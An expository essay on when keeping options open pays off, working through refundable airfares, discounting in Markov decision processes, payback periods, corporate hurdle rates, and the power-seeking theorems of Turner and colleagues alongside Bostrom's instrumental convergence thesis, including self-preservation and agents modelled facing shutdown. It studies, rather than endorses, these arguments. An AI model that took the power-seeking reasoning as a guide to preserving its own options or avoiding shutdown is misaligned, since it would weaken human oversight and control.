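# When keeping options open does not pay: short horizons, steep discounting and the payback of flexibility

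## What an open option costs and what it returns

Keeping an option open means preserving the ability to take an action later without committing to it. A traveller does this by paying extra for a refundable ticket, and a firm does it by holding an undeveloped site. Doing so usually requires giving something up now for a possible benefit later. An agent that will not be there later, or that gives later benefits little weight, can therefore lose by keeping options open. Economists and decision theorists have long studied when the trade is worth making. The question also matters in AI safety, where, according to a well-known argument, capable AI systems will preserve their options almost whatever their goals are.

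### A refundable ticket

Airlines charge extra for the option to cancel and get a refund. Escobari and Jindapon (2014), in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, recorded the cheapest refundable and non-refundable fares on 96 US flights that left on the same Thursday in June 2006, from 82 days before departure to the day before. The refundable fares were on average 51% higher.

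Suppose, then, that a non-refundable seat costs $200 and a refundable one $302, that the trip is worth more than $302 to the buyer if it happens, and that the buyer will find out a week before departure whether it will. If the chance of travelling is one half, the refundable ticket returns $302 half of the time, or $151 on average, for an extra $102. The buyer comes out $49 ahead. If the trip is 90% certain, the refund is worth only about $30 on average and the same $102 is mostly wasted. The two tickets come out level when the chance of travelling is about 66%. (This is for a buyer who cares only about average cost. One who dislikes risk would pay somewhat more for the refund.)

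The extra $102 is the *cost of keeping the option*, meaning whatever the agent pays or forgoes to keep the option available. The $151 is the *flexibility gain*, meaning how much better the agent does, on average, by choosing later among several courses than by being tied to one. The *delay* is the time between paying the cost and the first flexibility gain, here the weeks between buying the ticket and getting the money back. The option also has an end date, because the right to cancel lapses when the plane leaves. An agent can have its own end date, called its *horizon*, which is the last step whose rewards it counts at all. A traveller who cared about nothing after Tuesday would get no benefit from a refund that arrived on Wednesday.

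Escobari and Jindapon found that the gap between refundable and non-refundable fares shrank as departure approached, mostly in the last two weeks. They argue that travellers learn during those weeks whether they will fly, and that a buyer who already knows has no reason to pay for the right to decide later. Hotels seem to behave differently. *Sticky price for declining risk* (Lacetera, 2024) finds that the premium for a refundable room does not fall as the uncertainty resolves, and suggests that hotels profit from guests who overestimate their chance of cancelling. The price of an option therefore does not reliably show how much it is worth to the person holding it.

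Escobari and Jindapon's model does not discount for time, so a refund in two months counts the same as cash today. Most of the interesting cases require discounting later returns.

### Rewards, states and discounting

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, a set of actions, and a numerical reward that the agent collects at each step. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for acting, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over actions for each state. "Fly if the trip is on, otherwise claim the refund" is a policy, though someone with a non-refundable ticket never reaches a state where the refund part applies. Some states are terminal, meaning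 the agent cannot leave them, and researchers usually model an agent's shutdown as a terminal state.

The agent's aim is to make the total of its rewards as large as possible on average, with later rewards counting for less. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it and so on, the total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of waiting. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for 35% of its size, and at γ = 0.5 it counts for 0.1%. A low γ therefore means steep discounting. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020) call such an agent "myopic". Much of the AI literature, including those slides, calls γ the "discount rate", which can confuse readers from economics, where the discount rate is a percentage per period that rises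 with impatience.

A horizon ends the sum of rewards at a fixed step, and discounting makes later rewards count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates tasks that last a fixed number of steps from tasks that go on indefinitely with discounted rewards, but an agent can have both a last step and a discount factor below 1.

Discounting roughly limits how far ahead an agent looks, even when there is no last step. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the *effective horizon*. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. When γ is near 1, a reward loses half its weight in about 0.7 times the effective horizon. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter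 measure, the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5%, the measure gives 29 steps at γ = 0.9.

Discounting can represent an uncertain lifespan as well as a preference for early rewards. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to a 1−γ chance, at every step, of permanently entering a "death" state that gives no reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore makes the same choices as a perfectly patient agent that faces a 10% risk of dying at each step.

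### Where the flexibility gain comes from

Suppose an agent has k courses of action, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent is tied to a single course, it gets 1/2 on average. If it can see all k values before choosing, it takes the largest. The probability that all k values fall below x is xᵏ, so the probability that the largest exceeds x is 1 − xᵏ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average of k/(k+1).

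| Courses to choose from | Average worth of the best | Added by the last course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | |
| 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 0.009 |

The second option adds a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the tenth less than a hundredth. An agent that already has a few good options should therefore give up very little for one more.

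The gains in the table depend on the assumptions behind them. If the amounts range only from 0.45 to 0.55, every gain shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the courses always turn out equally good, having more of them brings no gain. The agent also gains nothing if it has to choose before it can tell the courses apart, because the average is then 1/2 for every k.

In an MDP the gain can recur at every step. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example where each state's reward is an independent draw from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a terminal state collects the same reward forever, which is worth 5 on average at γ = 0.9. An agent that can either stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there gets 6.5 on average. The difference of 1.5 is the discounted sum of the table's gain of one sixth, collected at every step after the first. At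 γ = 0.5 the difference is only one sixth.

The averages can be understood in two ways, which are easily confused in discussions of AI systems. In the ticket case, the agent does not know what the courses will be worth but finds out before it has to choose. In Turner and colleagues' example, the rewards are fixed, but an outside observer does not know which reward function the agent has. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. But an agent that already knows its favourite course, and is sure to be able to take it, gains nothing from the others and has no reason to give anything up to keep them, even if the average over all possible agents is well above zero.

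### The claim that options help with most goals

The best-known argument about what advanced AI systems will pursue starts from the observer's ignorance. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls its conclusion the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because in many situations reaching them makes success more likely for a wide range of final goals (goals an agent has for their own sake). Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes keeping one's options open among the goals that writers in this tradition have proposed, and several of Bostrom's items are ways of doing that. Turner and colleagues prove a version of the claim for MDPs. In its simplest form,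 the claim is that options help with most goals, so most capable agents will preserve them.

Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. He grants that the costs of knowledge and technology can exceed their benefits, and a footnote gives a very high discount rate (in the economist's sense) as one reason why even an unrivalled superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped. Another footnote qualifies this with the example of an agent that discounts exponentially and is deciding whether to launch one more space probe 100 million years from now. The resources the probe would bring back count for almost nothing today, but the cost of launching it is discounted by practically the same factor. Steep discounting penalises the delay between the cost and the gain, so if both are far away, it makes little difference to whether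 the gain is worth the cost.

The weakest part of the simple claim is its "so". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis in two: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, and that agents would pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same point about wealth. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money above the time it would take to get it. In another of Gallow's examples, which is close to pure impatience, a superintelligent agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for hoarded resources or advanced technology, because acquiring them would delay the delivery.

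A version of the claim still follows from weak assumptions. Tarsney considers an agent moving through a decision tree, where each complete strategy yields a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. In Tarsney's simplest sense, one position in the tree gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. The larger set is never worse, because whatever the agent would have picked from the smaller set is still there. For some possible goals it is strictly better, because for any added lottery there are utility functions that rank it above everything in the smaller set. An agent with randomly generated goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the larger set. For example, if the smaller set holds only outcome A and the larger offers a free choice between A and B, half of all agents prefer B and choose the larger set. The other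 half prefer A, which they can get either way, and Tarsney has them toss a coin, so a random agent chooses the larger set with probability three in four.

Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark that "[c]ost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", which Gallow regards as true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Cost-free birthday candles are worth having in the same sense, but nobody predicts that a superintelligence will acquire them. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still be informative. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser is respected, although information is hardly ever free. Tarsney adds that every agent with any preferences will run some sufficiently small risk to get the larger set of options if it improves on the smaller one in every direction. This means that, whatever the agent wants, each lottery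 in the smaller set has a slightly better neighbour in the larger.

How small the cost must be is left open, and nearly every practical question depends on it. Once keeping an option costs something, the inclusion result no longer applies, because the larger set no longer contains the smaller one. Someone who buys a refundable ticket and flies ends up with the trip and $302 less, and can no longer have the trip for $200. Tarsney accepts that most real choices, if not all, involve this kind of trade-off. Gallow notes that even a free menu has a drawback when it is long, because the agent has to spend effort going through it. Tarsney's agents value only final outcomes, so delay counts against an option only if the description of the outcome includes when it arrives.

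A small game of Gallow's illustrates how much discounting can change an agent's willingness to wait. Each day the agent may take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes, randomly drawn preferences and no penalty for waiting, the first prize is the agent's favourite one time in five, so the agent waits in the other 80% of cases. If instead each prize's worth is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and each day of waiting multiplies that worth by γ, the agent takes the first prize in about 37% of cases at γ = 0.9 and about 73% at γ = 0.5.

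## The break-even condition: cost, delay, horizon and discounting

In Gallow's game, the only drawback of waiting is that later prizes count for less. Most options also have a price, like the extra $102 for a refundable ticket. If the gain is the same at every step, a short formula shows whether the price is worth paying.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose an agent pays a cost c now, at step 0. Nothing comes back until step d. From then on the option brings an average flexibility gain of v at every step, up to and including the agent's last step, T. A gain at step t has weight γᵗ, so keeping the option pays when

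v(γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + … + γᵀ) > c.

For γ below 1, the sum in brackets equals γᵈ(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵈ⁺¹)/(1−γ). If the agent has no last step, this becomes γᵈ/(1−γ), and the condition is

c < v × γᵈ × 1/(1−γ).

The right-hand side is the most the agent should give up for flexibility. It equals the gain per step times the effective horizon, multiplied by γᵈ to account for the delay. With a delay of five steps, this limit is 5.9 times the gain per step for an agent with γ = 0.9 and one sixteenth of the gain per step for an agent with γ = 0.5.

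The worked example for the rest of this section has a cost of 1, a gain of 0.3 per step and a delay of 5 steps.

| Step | Gains so far, no discounting | Gains so far, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 2.10 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 1.01 |

The *payback period* is the time until the gains add up to the cost. Without discounting, it is 8 steps here. An agent whose last step is 7 collects gains of 0.9 against a cost of 1, so it loses by keeping the option, however little it discounts. The *discounted payback period* uses discounted gains instead. At γ = 0.9 it is 12 steps, so an agent that discounts at this rate has to last four steps longer to recover the cost.

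As γ falls further, the discounted payback period grows without limit. With no end date, the whole series of gains is worth exactly 1 when γ is about 0.859. This is the *break-even discount factor*. An agent with a lower γ never recovers the cost, even if it goes on forever. An end date raises the break-even value, steeply so when the end comes soon after payback:

| Agent's last step | Break-even γ |
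|---|---|
| 7 | none (the option always loses) |
| 8 | 0.972 |
| 10 | 0.923 |
| 12 | 0.899 |
| 20 | 0.868 |
| no end | 0.859 |

The delay has a similar effect. With no end date, the break-even γ drops to 0.769 if the gains start at step 1 and rises to 0.930 if they start at step 20.

The cost can also be the rewards that the agent forgoes along the way. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place where every step brings a reward of 1. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so staying is better exactly when ε > γᴴ. If ε is 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.9 will walk 43 steps, but not 44, for a reward a hundred times larger. To walk 1,000 steps, it would need a γ above 0.9954, or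 an effective horizon of only about 218 steps, which is enough because the reward at the end is so much larger. Denis remarks that people who train such agents mostly set γ around 0.9 and rarely explain why. They may therefore rule out long walks unintentionally.

### An end date and a discount factor are different limits

A hard end date and a discount factor can lead to opposite choices, because discounting shrinks later gains by degrees but never removes them.

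Whether a deadline or discounting makes an agent more short-sighted can depend on the option on offer. Suppose one agent is perfectly patient but stops after step 10, while another never stops but has γ = 0.8, and so an effective horizon of 5 steps. In the worked example, the agent with the deadline collects six gains totalling 1.8 and should keep the option open. The discounting agent values the endless series of gains at only 0.49 and should not. If a single gain of 20 at step 11 replaces the series, the choices reverse. The discounting agent values that gain at 1.72 and keeps the option open, but the agent with the deadline does not, because a gain after step 10, however large, comes too late for it.

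The second half of this example needs a large late gain. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a bound on the value of late rewards. If no reward exceeds r, everything from step τ onwards is worth at most rγ^τ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.8, with gains of at most 1 per step, everything from step 11 onwards is worth at most 0.43. The discounting agent would give up 1 unit of reward for it only if the gains could exceed about 2.3 per step.

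An agent with an end date also changes its behaviour as the end approaches. In the worked example, a patient agent should keep its options open when it has at least 8 steps left, but not when it has fewer. An agent with a constant γ and no end date makes the same choice at every step. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds.

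### A chance of ending at every step

Most agents do not know when they will end. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per period that the agent or its opportunity ends. A constant hazard rate acts like discounting. A gain at step t counts only if both last that long, which has probability (1−h)ᵗ, and it then has weight γᵗ. The agent should therefore choose as if its discount factor were γ(1−h).

With γ = 0.99 and no hazard, the gains in the worked example are worth 28.5, against a cost of 1. A hazard rate of 15% per step lowers the discount factor to 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84. The gains are then worth only 0.80, so even a very patient agent should refuse. The break-even hazard rate is about 13%. The same multiplication applies if the opportunity may vanish while the agent survives, as with an investment that a rival could make first.

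A random end still differs from a fixed one. An agent with a 10% hazard rate lasts ten steps on average but has a 28% chance of reaching step 12, so gains that begin at step 12 have some value to it, whereas they have none to an agent that is certain to stop after step 10.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace the equivalence between hazard and discounting to Puterman's textbook on MDPs. Their examples of events that end the process include engine failure, death, and a person shutting down a robot. They also point out the main limitation of the equivalence, which is that a single γ represents the risk accurately only if the chance of ending is the same in every state and whatever the agent does. An agent that buys a spare engine changes its own hazard rate, so one fixed discount factor no longer represents the risk accurately.

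### When more patience counts against the option

In all the cases so far, the costs come before the gains. Raising γ therefore gives every gain more weight without changing the initial cost, so more patience can only favour the option. This is no longer guaranteed when keeping or using an option creates costs later.

Consider a mining licence that costs 1 today, brings a profit of 2.5 after one step, and obliges the owner to pay 1.54 for cleaning up the site after two. It is worth

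−1 + 2.5γ − 1.54γ².

This is zero at γ = 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and at γ = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The licence pays only between these values. For a less patient agent, the discounted profit does not cover the price. A more patient agent loses because the clean-up bill counts at nearly its full size, and with no discounting the loss is 0.04. Even at the best γ, about 0.81, the licence gains less than 0.015.

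The economists' *discount rate* ρ equals (1−γ)/γ, so a higher γ means a lower ρ. The licence breaks even at 10% per step (the higher γ) and at 40% (the lower γ). Such a break-even rate is called an internal rate of return (IRR), and many firms approve a project if its IRR exceeds the minimum return they require. This rule is simple to apply to the worked example, which has a single IRR of about 16.4% per step, but it gives no clear answer for the licence, which has two. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) mention multiple IRRs as one of the cases where the rule can lead to a different decision from net present value, the sum of the discounted cash flows.

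The payback period also needs a more careful definition here. Sokolov (2025), in *Defining the payback period for nonconventional cash flows*, argues for the time after which the balance never again falls below zero. Sokolov starts from three requirements. The definition should agree with the obvious answer for a single outlay followed by a single receipt, a project whose balance is always at least as high as another's should never have a longer payback period, and two projects that each pay back within a given time should also do so when combined. Only the last break-even point meets all three. Without discounting, the licence's running balance goes from −1 to +1.5 and then to −0.04, so by this definition it never pays back, though some writers would say that it does so after one step, when the balance first turns positive. At γ = 0.8, the balance goes from −1 to +1 and then to about +0.01,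 so the licence pays back after one step. An impatient agent can thus have a shorter payback period than a patient one.

Longer sequences of gains and costs allow more reversals. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of break-even values of γ is at most the number of times the cash flow changes sign, which is once in the worked example and twice for the licence. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that there is no general limit. For any even number of thresholds between 0 and 1, however closely or widely spaced, there is an MDP with just two policies where the only optimal policy switches from one to the other at each threshold.

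In their construction, the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a chain of states that delivers a fixed sequence of rewards and penalties. The value of the chain is a polynomial in γ, with the rewards as its coefficients, and a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any chosen set of points. To place the thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the chain needs rewards of about 0.9, 1.0417, −3.6458, 5.2083 and −2.6042. Stopping is then best for γ below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and above 0.8, and entering the chain is best in the two ranges between. An agent that gradually became more patient would switch between the two options four times. As with the licence, little is at stake, because the chain never beats stopping by more than about 0.004. Larger rewards and penalties would widen the margin without moving the thresholds.

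A more patient agent always keeps more options open if each option's costs all come before its gains, but this may not hold otherwise.

### How much patience is enough

The reversals eventually stop as γ approaches 1. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times unless they are identical throughout. Only finitely many policies need comparing, because it is enough to consider those that assign one definite action to each state. There is therefore a last crossing below 1, and above it the ranking of the policies no longer changes.

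A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is *Blackwell optimal*, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one always exists. By the same reasoning, the range of γ divides into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates. In the worked example with no end date, the Blackwell-optimal choice is to keep the option, and the last crossing is at γ = 0.859. For the mining licence, it is to refuse, and the last crossing is at γ = 0.909.

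Grand-Clément and Petrik correct a common misreading of the definition. In their example, the agent can take 1 now, get 6 after one step and lose 8 after two, or get 8/3 after one step and lose 16/9 after two. Taking 1 now is optimal when γ is at most 1/4 or at least 1/2. An agent with a γ above 1/2 will not necessarily choose it, however, because at exactly γ = 3/4 the third option is also worth 1, although it is worse at every higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the level above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which here is 3/4.

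If a task has a fixed end, a Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal without discounting. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this. It also shows that for any finite collection of such tasks, a single discount factor γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for all of them, by taking the highest of the individual thresholds. In the worked example with a last step of 12, any γ above 0.899 leads to the same choice as no discounting.

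How mild the discounting must be depends on the problem, and the requirement can be extreme. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study two-player games that include MDPs as a special case. They cite worst-case constructions with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold is of the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. With 90 states, that is about a billion steps. If the transitions are deterministic and one asks only for the best long-run average reward, the required effective horizon grows no faster than the cube of n.

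Setting γ above the threshold may not be enough in practice. Denis shows that in problems with distant rewards, the Blackwell-optimal policy and a worse one can still have nearly the same value at the starting point. A learning algorithm that guarantees only an approximately optimal result may then return the worse policy.

### Payback cut-offs and hurdle rates

Firms apply versions of the break-even condition to all kinds of investments. A firm that uses a payback cut-off rejects any project that takes longer than a set time to recover its cost, so the cut-off works like a hard end date. A hurdle rate, the minimum return a firm requires, works like a discount factor.

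The payback rule is consistently among the most popular methods in surveys of managers, according to Sokolov, but finance textbooks almost universally criticise it for ignoring the time value of money and everything that happens after the cut-off. An earlier paper, *NPV, IRR, PI, PP, and DPP* (Sokolov, 2023), finds that payback measures are the better choice if a project's duration is uncertain, for instance because outside events may end it early. Likewise, an agent in the worked example that is unsure how long it will last needs to know that the payback period is 8 steps.

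A cut-off can be much stricter than it sounds. Take a factory that installs energy-saving equipment only if the savings repay the price within two years. Suppose that the equipment costs 2 and saves 1 at the end of each year, so that it just passes. The discount rate at which the purchase breaks even then depends on how long the equipment lasts:

| Life of the equipment | Break-even discount rate | As a yearly γ |
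|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 23% | 0.81 |
| 5 years | 41% | 0.71 |
| 10 years | 49% | 0.67 |
| 20 years | 50% | 0.67 |

For equipment that lasts ten years, a two-year payback cut-off amounts to requiring a return of 49% a year. No single discount rate reproduces the rule, because the cut-off is the same for equipment that lasts three years or twenty, whereas a firm that discounts future returns would take the equipment's lifespan into account.

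The hurdle rates that firms report are lower than this, but still well above their cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber collected the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with analysts and investors between 2002 and 2021. Research assistants read about 74,000 transcript paragraphs and recorded 2,728 discount rates from 1,284 firms, most of them large. The average was 15.7% a year, or γ ≈ 0.86. The firms' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%, or γ ≈ 0.92. The software company Intuit, for example, put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% in 2014 and used a hurdle rate of 15%.

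If each step of the worked example is a year and the gains have no end date, they are worth about 2.6 at the average cost of capital but only 1.07 at the average hurdle rate. An option that looks very good to the firm's investors would therefore barely pass the firm's own hurdle rate. Five per cent of the recorded hurdle rates were above 27.5%, and at 27.5% the gains are worth 0.41.

Part of this gap arises because many firms leave overhead, such as the cost to headquarters of administering a new project, out of their forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. Where Gormsen and Huber were certain that the forecasts included all overhead, the average rate was 11.5%. The remaining gap of about 3 percentage points better measures how much more steeply firms discount than their cost of capital justifies.

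A survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a trade body, suggests that this behaviour is far from universal. AFP's *Calibrate your hurdle rate with the latest research on cost of capital* reports that 62% of organisations use their cost of capital as the hurdle rate and 38% set the hurdle higher. Smaller and privately held firms are particularly likely to set it higher, according to AFP's press release. These figures are compatible with an average gap of 3 points across all firms if the 38% add about 8 points on average. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check.

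Firms are also slow to change their discount rates. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a summary of the pair's research, reports that most firms revise their estimated cost of capital every year but update their discount rate less than once in five years. As capital became cheaper in the United States, the average gap between the discount rate and the cost of capital grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. Many managers defend stable rates by saying they keep investment disciplined. The gap does seem to affect investment. When it widens by one percentage point, a firm's investment rate over the following year is on average 0.8 points lower.

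A firm may set a high hurdle rate today to keep open the option of investing later, rather than out of impatience. Gormsen and Huber find that when risk rises, firms whose assets are hard to put to another use raise their discount rates by more than other firms do. One would expect this of firms that want to see how things turn out before they commit.

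## More choices later or fewer choices now: what the power-seeking theorems say about discounting

The worked example in the previous section took the gain per step as given. For an AI system whose goals are not yet known, that gain has to be worked out, which Turner and colleagues do by averaging over possible reward functions. Their theorems are the most precise form of the claim that options help with most goals. Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor, but only if the extra options come without delay, while others allow any delay, but only if the agent does not discount. Most practical cases involve both some delay and some discounting.

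The results on discounting are spread over two versions of the paper. Version 6, from December 2020, contains a worked example with two end states against three, a result on delay, a condition for when the best action depends on γ, and a counterexample at γ = 0.12. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13, discussed below, have those numbers in a later version. (Version 6 has a Theorem 6.9 too, but it covers only γ = 1, whereas Proposition 6.9 of the later version covers every γ.)

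### How POWER is defined

Let V*(s, γ) be the most that an agent with a particular reward function R can expect to collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The POWER of the state is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s to begin with, over which the agent has no control. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

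In the small example from the first section, the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, and the state from which the agent can also move to a neighbour has a POWER of 2/3.

Both figures are the same at every γ because the formula divides out the effect of discounting. That makes POWER convenient for comparing states, but to find how much reward an agent should give up to get from one to the other, one has to multiply the difference in POWER by γ/(1−γ). The difference of 1/6 here is worth 1.5 units of reward at γ = 0.9, as found earlier, but less than 0.02 at γ = 0.1.

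POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one included rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. In most of the examples below, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, usually uniform between 0 and 1.

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent finds the best course of action for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that, in this sense, a reader has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. They describe an environment where one state leads to two end states and another leads to three, but two of those three each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The state that leads to three end states has more POWER, but the other would be more useful to an agent that learns by trial and error.

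Information-theoretic empowerment is an alternative measure that uses a fixed horizon of n steps instead of a discount factor. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and they give an environment where the measure keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even.

### Two end states at once, or three after a wait

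Version 6 of the paper has an example that isolates the effect of delay. The agent can go straight to either of two end states and stay there permanently, or it can spend one step in a waiting state and then choose among three other end states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

The better of two end states is worth 2/3 per step on average. An agent that waits gets 1/2 on average for the first step and 3/4 for every step after that. With discounting, this comes to

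(1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

per step, which exceeds 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. The break-even rule of the previous section gives the same answer. Waiting costs 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 now and gains 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 at every later step, so it pays when 1/6 is less than 1/12 × γ/(1−γ).

Longer waits require more patience. Version 6 states the general result under the heading "delay decreases POWER", and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an exact formula. If the agent has no choice for ℓ steps, its POWER at the start of the wait is (1 − γ^ℓ) times the average reward plus γ^ℓ times its POWER at the end. The longer the wait, the closer its POWER at the start comes to that of an agent with no choices. With three end states after the wait, waiting is better on average when γ is above (2/3)^(1/ℓ).

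More end states lower the threshold, but only up to a point. With n end states after the wait, γ^ℓ has to exceed (n+1)/(3(n−1)).

| End states after the wait | Threshold γ, 1-step wait | 10-step wait | 100-step wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.960 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.943 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.407 | 0.914 | 0.991 |
| unlimited | 0.333 | 0.896 | 0.989 |

With three end states, the effective horizon has to be about two and a half times as long as the wait for waiting to be worthwhile (25 steps for a ten-step wait, 247 for a hundred). An agent with γ below 1/3 loses on average by waiting even one step, however many end states it can then choose from, because no end state can be worth more than 1 per step. If rewards had no upper limit, the best of enough end states could make up for any delay.

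### An agent that already knows its goal

The 2/3 threshold applies to an agent that has to pick a branch before it learns what the end states are worth. If the agent knows its reward function from the start, an outside observer would instead ask how likely the agent is to wait.

Let M₂ be the better of the two immediate end states, w the reward in the waiting state and M₃ the best of the three later end states. The agent waits if

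(1−γ)w + γM₃ > M₂.

M₂ falls below a number y when both draws do, which has probability y². The probability of waiting is therefore the average of the square of the left-hand side:

(1−γ)² × 1/3 + 2γ(1−γ) × 1/2 × 3/4 + γ² × 3/5.

Here 1/3 is the average of w², 1/2 is the average of w, 3/4 is the average of M₃, and 3/5 is the average of M₃². Multiplying out gives 1/3 + γ/12 + 11γ²/60.

| γ | Chance that waiting is best |
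|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.667 | 47% |
| 0.753 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 56% |
| 1 | 60% |

The two ends of the table are easy to check. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. The waiting state is one of three candidates, so it has the highest reward a third of the time. At γ = 1, only the end states count, and three of the five are reached through the waiting state.

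Waiting is worth more on average once γ exceeds 2/3, but half of all reward functions favour it only at γ ≈ 0.75. Between these values, most reward functions still favour not waiting. The thresholds differ because the average depends on how much better one branch is, while the majority depends only on which branch is better. The better of two draws is usually high but occasionally low, whereas the value of the waiting branch varies less. At γ = 2/3, the immediate pair is better 53% of the time, but when waiting is better, its average margin is about 13% larger than the immediate pair's. For a ten-step wait, the thresholds are 0.960 for the average and about 0.973 for the majority.

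Whether agents in this example "tend" to keep their options open also depends on whether waiting is compared with the two immediate end states together or with each one separately. At γ = 0.12, an agent waits with probability 35% and goes to one of those end states with probability 65%. Each end state is the best choice only 33% of the time, though, so waiting is still the most likely single action, as it is at every γ above 0.

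Delay can count against the state with more options even when the agent is almost perfectly patient. In an appendix to the later version, Turner and colleagues compare an action that leads to a state from which the agent can end up in any of three places with one that leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them, but sooner. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet the action leading to the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This is because an agent whose favourite place is one of the two does better by taking the quicker route. Seeking POWER is therefore not the same as acting optimally, as Turner and colleagues say explicitly.

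### Which theorems hold for an impatient agent

Proposition 6.9 of the later version covers every γ from 0 to 1. It applies when the agent's options after one action contain a copy of its options after another. This means that, once the states are relabelled, every course on the smaller branch has a counterpart on the larger one that matches it at every time step. The action leading to the larger branch then tends to give the agent more POWER and tends to be optimal.

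The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the smaller branch strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the matching states makes the larger branch strictly better. Every reward function that favours the smaller branch therefore has a partner that favours the larger one. So among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the larger branch as the smaller.

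Discounting does not affect this argument because matching courses reach corresponding states at the same time, so each reward has the same weight before and after the swap. The proposition is similar to Tarsney's result about larger sets of lotteries, which also requires that the agent give up nothing to get the extra options. It does not apply to the example of two end states against three, because the larger branch contains a copy of the pair but reaches it one step later.

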